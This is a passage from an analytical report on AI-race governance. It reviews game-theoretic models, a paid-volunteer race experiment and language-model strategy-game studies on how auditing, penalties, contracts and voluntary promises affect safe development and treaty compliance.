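Governments might also pay auditors for each violation they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines this idea using a model in which AI companies buy oversight from competing private regulators. Companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever strategies have worked best.

In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each violation they find can fail to reward the careful ones. If companies learn which regulators are careful, they behave safely under those and cut corners under the others. A careful regulator then bears the cost of its work but rarely finds a violation that would earn it a bounty. Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

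In an invented example, careful work costs an auditor 1, companies comply only under careful auditors, and careless auditors notice nothing. With a bounty of 4 for each violation found, a careful auditor has no violations to find and loses 1, while a careless one breaks even, so nobody is careful. If the government instead pays every auditor 4, except those it catches missing a violation, and it discovers half of the missed violations, a careful auditor earns 3 and a careless one earns 2 on average. Careful auditors earn more than careless ones as long as the government discovers more than a quarter of the missed violations.

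The government therefore still needs some ability to detect violations itself. The payment scheme also works less well if companies comply regardless of who audits them, because a careless auditor then has no violations to miss. Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat would help, since they can expose a made-up reading even at a compliant company.

### The number of competing companies

Honest audits do not remove the reward for being first. In the paper whose contest model gave the value of a month's lead, Gan examines how that reward grows with the number of laboratories. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

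A laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only the damage to itself. With three laboratories, Gan calculates that each will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard over the period by about 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three and maximises their joint profit, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from competition between the laboratories, because a common rule leaves their relative positions unchanged.

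| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two, racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three, racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five, racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three, under a common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability. When he recalibrates the model to a 25 per cent risk for three racing laboratories, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, which is a smaller but still large benefit.

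Gan applies the model to the White House Accord. In the main example, safety work takes 5 per cent of computing power. If audits raised this to 25 per cent at all three laboratories, the laboratories would respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. This shift is risk compensation again, and penalties for failing the audits would not curb it. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

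*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Each company chooses its safety effort as well as its speed. In the model, as the number of companies grows, they shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from any catastrophe.

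In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. This may help to explain why developers ask governments to restrain them. Such requests may be self-interested, and they do not show that the companies would comply without inspections.

The two papers differ on what one company can achieve alone. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, when one company credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, which can leave every company better off. In Gan's main example, slight restraint by one laboratory has almost no effect on its rivals. If one laboratory nearly stops, the others reduce their capability share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

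Limits on computing power also have mixed effects. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of companies. If there are few, extra resources may leave more for safety, so a chip shortage could make the industry less safe.

Mergers could reduce risk, according to both models, and would leave inspectors with fewer companies to watch. But a government with only one leading AI company would lose more by punishing it and would be more tempted to shield it. Competition law is another obstacle. Gan notes that even the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. He distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting such limits would be harmless.

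## How people and populations respond to monitoring and penalties

The compliance condition assumes that each party weighs what it would gain and lose by cheating. Companies and governments may instead copy a successful rival, stick to old habits or take risks because they are losing. Researchers have studied such behaviour in simulated populations, paid volunteers and language models, but apparently not in governments facing an AI agreement.

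### When developers copy success

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use a model in which developers imitate instead of calculating. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, safe work moves a developer one step forward at a small cost, while unsafe work moves it s steps and costs nothing. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. But a winner that ignored safety throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. (This p_r has nothing to do with the detection probability p.)

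The population contains 100 developers, each following one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the first is to copy it. Occasionally a developer tries the other strategy at random. The model calculates how much of the time the population works safely in the long run.

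With s = 1.5 and the paper's other values, the prize is worth 100 per round when divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish. Two safe developers therefore get 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so they get 75 each per round before accounting for disasters. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 150 per round, and its rival gets almost nothing. The table leaves out the small earnings during the race.

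| Disaster risk (p_r) | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe work, which is better for both |
| **60%** | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe work, which is worse for both |
| **70%** | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe work, which is worse for both |
| **85%** | 50 | 22.5 | 11.25 | Safe work |

Both developers do better with unsafe work when p_r is below 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33. Safe work spreads only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78, because it is then the better choice for a developer whose next rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between 0.33 and 0.78, both developers would do better with safe work, but unsafe work spreads.

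This middle zone contains both dilemmas that parties to an agreement may face. Up to a risk of about 0.67, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains by working unsafely even if its rival is safe. Between 0.67 and 0.78, they are in a trust dilemma. At a risk of 0.70, for example, a developer does best to work safely if its rival does, but it should choose to do so only if it expects at least 82 per cent of its rivals to be safe. Verification could work without penalties only in the trust dilemma.

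Outside the middle zone, penalties for unsafe work are either unnecessary or harmful in this model. When the risk is above 78 per cent, developers end up working safely without them. At a risk of 20 per cent, a penalty that made both developers work safely would reduce their payoffs from 60 to 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Regulators would find it hard to avoid this by adjusting the penalty to the risk, because they often cannot measure the risk of a new technology until people are using it widely.

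However, the model counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also did more than 50 units of harm to outsiders, on the same scale, safe work would be better for society even at a 20 per cent risk. A catastrophe could do far more harm than that. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies more to ordinary AI products than to the systems an international agreement would limit.

Imitation also poorly describes how a few large states compete. The United States and China will not have many earlier races whose winners they can copy, and a single disaster could leave nobody to learn from it. The division between the two dilemmas is more useful because it comes from the payoffs, so it would be the same for states that calculate their best strategy instead of imitating others.

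### Slowing unsafe rivals or helping safe ones

In an earlier model, presented in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can punish a rival that worked unsafely in the previous round by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. They can also reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up. Either measure slows the developer that uses it.

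Punishment works throughout the middle zone if it slows both developers equally, by at least s. Both then stop, so an unsafe developer can no longer win the prize by exploiting a safe one. With a weaker punishment, the unsafe developer still wins but takes longer. If each side loses one step per round, the punisher stands still and the unsafe developer advances only half a step per round. By the paper's formula, the unsafe developer then needs about 198 rounds to finish instead of 67. With the table's numbers, safe work would then spread at risks above about 0.6 instead of 0.78.

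Strong punishment can also suppress unsafe work where the risk is low and developers would be better off taking it. Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid this problem in several of their scenarios, because rewards make safe developers faster. Suppose each reward adds 0.6 to the recipient's speed and lowers the giver's own speed by 0.1. Two safe developers that reward each other then both go from a speed of 1 to 1.5, which is as fast as unsafe developers but without the risk of disaster.

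But a developer that accepted help without giving any would move at 1.6, while its helper slowed to 0.9. An agreement could prevent this by sharing knowledge through a common programme and excluding members that stopped contributing. Such rewards would suit an agreement that lets developers continue if they meet safety standards, but would be much less suitable for a pause.

Punishment is harder to apply between states than in the model, where a developer always notices unsafe work in time to respond in the next round. If inspectors noticed only a quarter of unsafe rounds, a one-step penalty would slow a violator from 1.5 steps per round to an average of 1.25, still faster than a safe rival. Removing its advantage would require a two-step penalty each time it was caught. That is more than the violator gains in a round, so the penalty would have to destroy some of its earlier work. A state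 could do this to a great power only through sabotage or with its prior consent.

### Voluntary promises

Penalties could instead apply only to developers that have promised to work safely. In the 2021 paper by Han and colleagues, two developers can make this promise before a race, and it binds them only if both agree. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without punishment. If a developer promises and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

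With this option, the simulated populations usually settle on the collectively better behaviour. At low risk, most developers refuse to promise and work unsafely. In the lower part of the middle zone, most promise, keep their word and punish those who break theirs. At higher risks, most work safely without promising. Developers that refuse to promise don't win easily, because those willing to promise also work unsafely when their rival refuses.

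Enforcement by partners works best when it sets the punisher back only a little, as when giving up 0.3 steps slows a cheat by a full step. If both lose one step, some cheats survive, but promises still lead to less unsafe work in the middle zone than punishment alone. Without the right to refuse, punishment causes over-regulation at low risk if it sets the punisher back only a little, and leaves a lot of unsafe work in the middle zone if it sets the punisher back further.

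An outside institution achieves similar results without slowing the safe developer. A penalty of one step per round slows a cheating developer to a speed of 0.5, so it loses to a safe rival, while a penalty of half a step only slows it to the rival's speed. The smaller penalty is less effective in the middle zone. The model omits the institution's running costs and assumes that the institution catches every cheat.

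The right to refuse is more dangerous in an international AI agreement than in the model. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, but in reality a disaster caused by a non-member could harm every member. Members in the model also respond to a refusal by working unsafely against that rival alone. A state could not do this, because it has only one national AI industry and could not keep strict rules towards one country while dropping them towards another. If members dropped their rules whenever a state refused to join, a single refusal could end the agreement. The model therefore supports voluntary promises best when the few states that matter all want to join but need protection from cheating.

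### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had real people play a similar game. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The participants played in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race.

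In each round, each player chose either safe work, which moved them one step, or unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose safe work and 2 if both chose unsafe work. If only one chose unsafe work, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. Each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

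A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe work. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe work in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance. The table gives the expected earnings of players who never change their choice, and how often participants actually chose unsafe work from the second round on.

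| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

The risk of a setback acts like an expected penalty for unsafe work, but participants responded to it only weakly. When the risk was 60 or 90 per cent, two players who were always safe would have earned far more than two who were always unsafe, yet participants still chose unsafe work more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that more people would play safe at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

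Participants in the 10 per cent group chose unsafe work more often, but the researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. The difference in behaviour is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for nationality and other personal characteristics, so some of it may reflect who took part.

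The experiment's main findings come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. One is that participants reacted to their rival's previous move. In a fairly simple analysis, a participant with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe work after a safe move by the rival would have had a 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one. But in an analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs, the chance rises only to 57 per cent, and the increase is not quite statistically significant. Some apparent reactions may come from pairs in which both players preferred unsafe work from the start.

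The effect of falling behind is also small. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, being one step further behind was associated with a rise in the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 57 per cent in the most detailed analysis. The data are consistent with anything from almost no increase to a rise to 64 per cent, and the effect is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, being behind was associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices, if anything. Players fell behind because of earlier choices, not because the researchers assigned them to a losing position, so the results do not establish that being behind caused them to take more risks.

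Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a copying model to typical behaviour in the three groups. In the best-fitting version, payoffs had little influence. A player had only a 62 per cent chance of copying another who had earned 50 units more, not far above the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. If governments responded this weakly, a penalty just above the calculated minimum would fail to deter many violations. Governments may respond more strongly, because they have expert staff and months to decide, while these volunteers had about 20 minutes and a few pounds at stake.

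Only winners could suffer a setback in the experiment, whereas in a real AI race a company or country that is behind can also cause an accident. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, choosing to stay half a step behind an unsafe rival was safer than winning. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people always respond to larger expected losses, but we cannot use it to estimate how large a penalty would deter a state.

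### Penalties that leave a party behind

Penalties such as denying a violator new chips or making it halt its training runs would slow it down, which could encourage a second violation if parties that are behind become more willing to take risks. In the running example, suppose the hope of catching up raises a laggard's payoff for cheating alone from 5 to 6. With δ = 0.8 and no further penalty, the required detection probability rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

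The experiment provides too little evidence to rule out such penalties. In the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state far behind may even try less hard. The effect of a penalty depends largely on whether it takes away the violator's means of catching up. A chip embargo that leaves a country without enough hardware for a dangerous training run restrains it even if it is desperate. A smaller restriction may strengthen its motive to cheat while leaving it able to do so.

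For minor breaches, taking a deposit or suspending trade benefits therefore seems better, since neither need change the parties' positions in the race. If the other parties restrict a violator's computing power, they could promise to restore some of it after each period of verified compliance, which would give the violator a legal way to recover.

Inspectors should monitor leaders as well as laggards. In the experiment, winners tended to have chosen unsafe work more often than losers, as expected when unsafe work is faster. Inspecting only the laggard could miss the leader's violations and would give the laggard good reason to think the agreement unfair.

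### Language models as players

Experiments with language models are quick and cheap to repeat. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a repeated security dilemma, in which each player fears that the other will strike first. In each period, the players chose to attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a player did best by attacking alone and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Each model played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320.

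| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| **Two players, unknown number of periods** | 65% |
| **Three players, unknown number of periods** | 81% |
| **Two players who know there are ten periods** | 100% |
| **Two players who can send public messages** | 42.5% |

A known end date removes the threat of future punishment. In a ten-period game, nobody has anything to lose by attacking in the tenth period, so there is no cooperation left to protect in the ninth, and so on back to the first. For an AI agreement, this is a reason to renew the treaty regularly before it expires. But that advice is already standard in game theory and was probably in the models' training data. In one game, Google's Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, the textbook name for this reasoning.

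The games provide little evidence about penalties, because an attack ended the game and nobody could punish it. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before the players had any experience of each other. The choice of model mattered at least as much as most of the rules. In the basic version, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked, while 87 per cent of the other three models' games ended in an attack. Chupilkin cautions against applying the results directly to states.

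In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing penalties. They gave 15 language models 1,535 one-off dilemmas based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. When the same model played both sides of a prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

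For six of the models, the researchers also added a short passage describing a contract, a payment or another arrangement meant to encourage cooperation. Without this passage, the models reached the best joint outcome in 62 per cent of all the dilemmas. The share rose by only 3 percentage points when the passage described a binding contract signed by the other side, but by 31 points when it described a trusted mediator recommending what to do. Contracts that penalised both sides for deviating also helped.

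These penalties cannot be used to test the compliance condition, because the text described them only as significant or substantial, without giving an amount or a chance of detection. The text also stated which action the contract required, so a model might choose that action because of the penalty or simply because the text made clear what a good party should do.

Contracts sometimes made matters worse. In a game of chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both suffer a disaster if neither does. When models were told that the other side had bound itself to give way, they often pressed ahead. Both sides received this message, so the share of games ending in disaster rose from 6 to 38 per cent. This is another reason for an agreement to bind both sides and to let each see that the other knows both are bound.

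The models' cooperation also depended heavily on how the researchers described the dilemma. When they removed the story and showed only the payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas fell from about 50 to 3 per cent among the 14 models tested both ways. Cobben and colleagues conclude that context shifts models towards cooperation. This sensitivity to wording makes the results a poor guide to what a state would do when its security is at stake.

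A language model also loses nothing when its side is attacked, and it has no voters, generals or companies to satisfy. Negotiators could still use these experiments to look for problems in a draft treaty. They could ask several models to find advantageous ways around a clause, then have lawyers and inspectors check whether a real government could use those methods.
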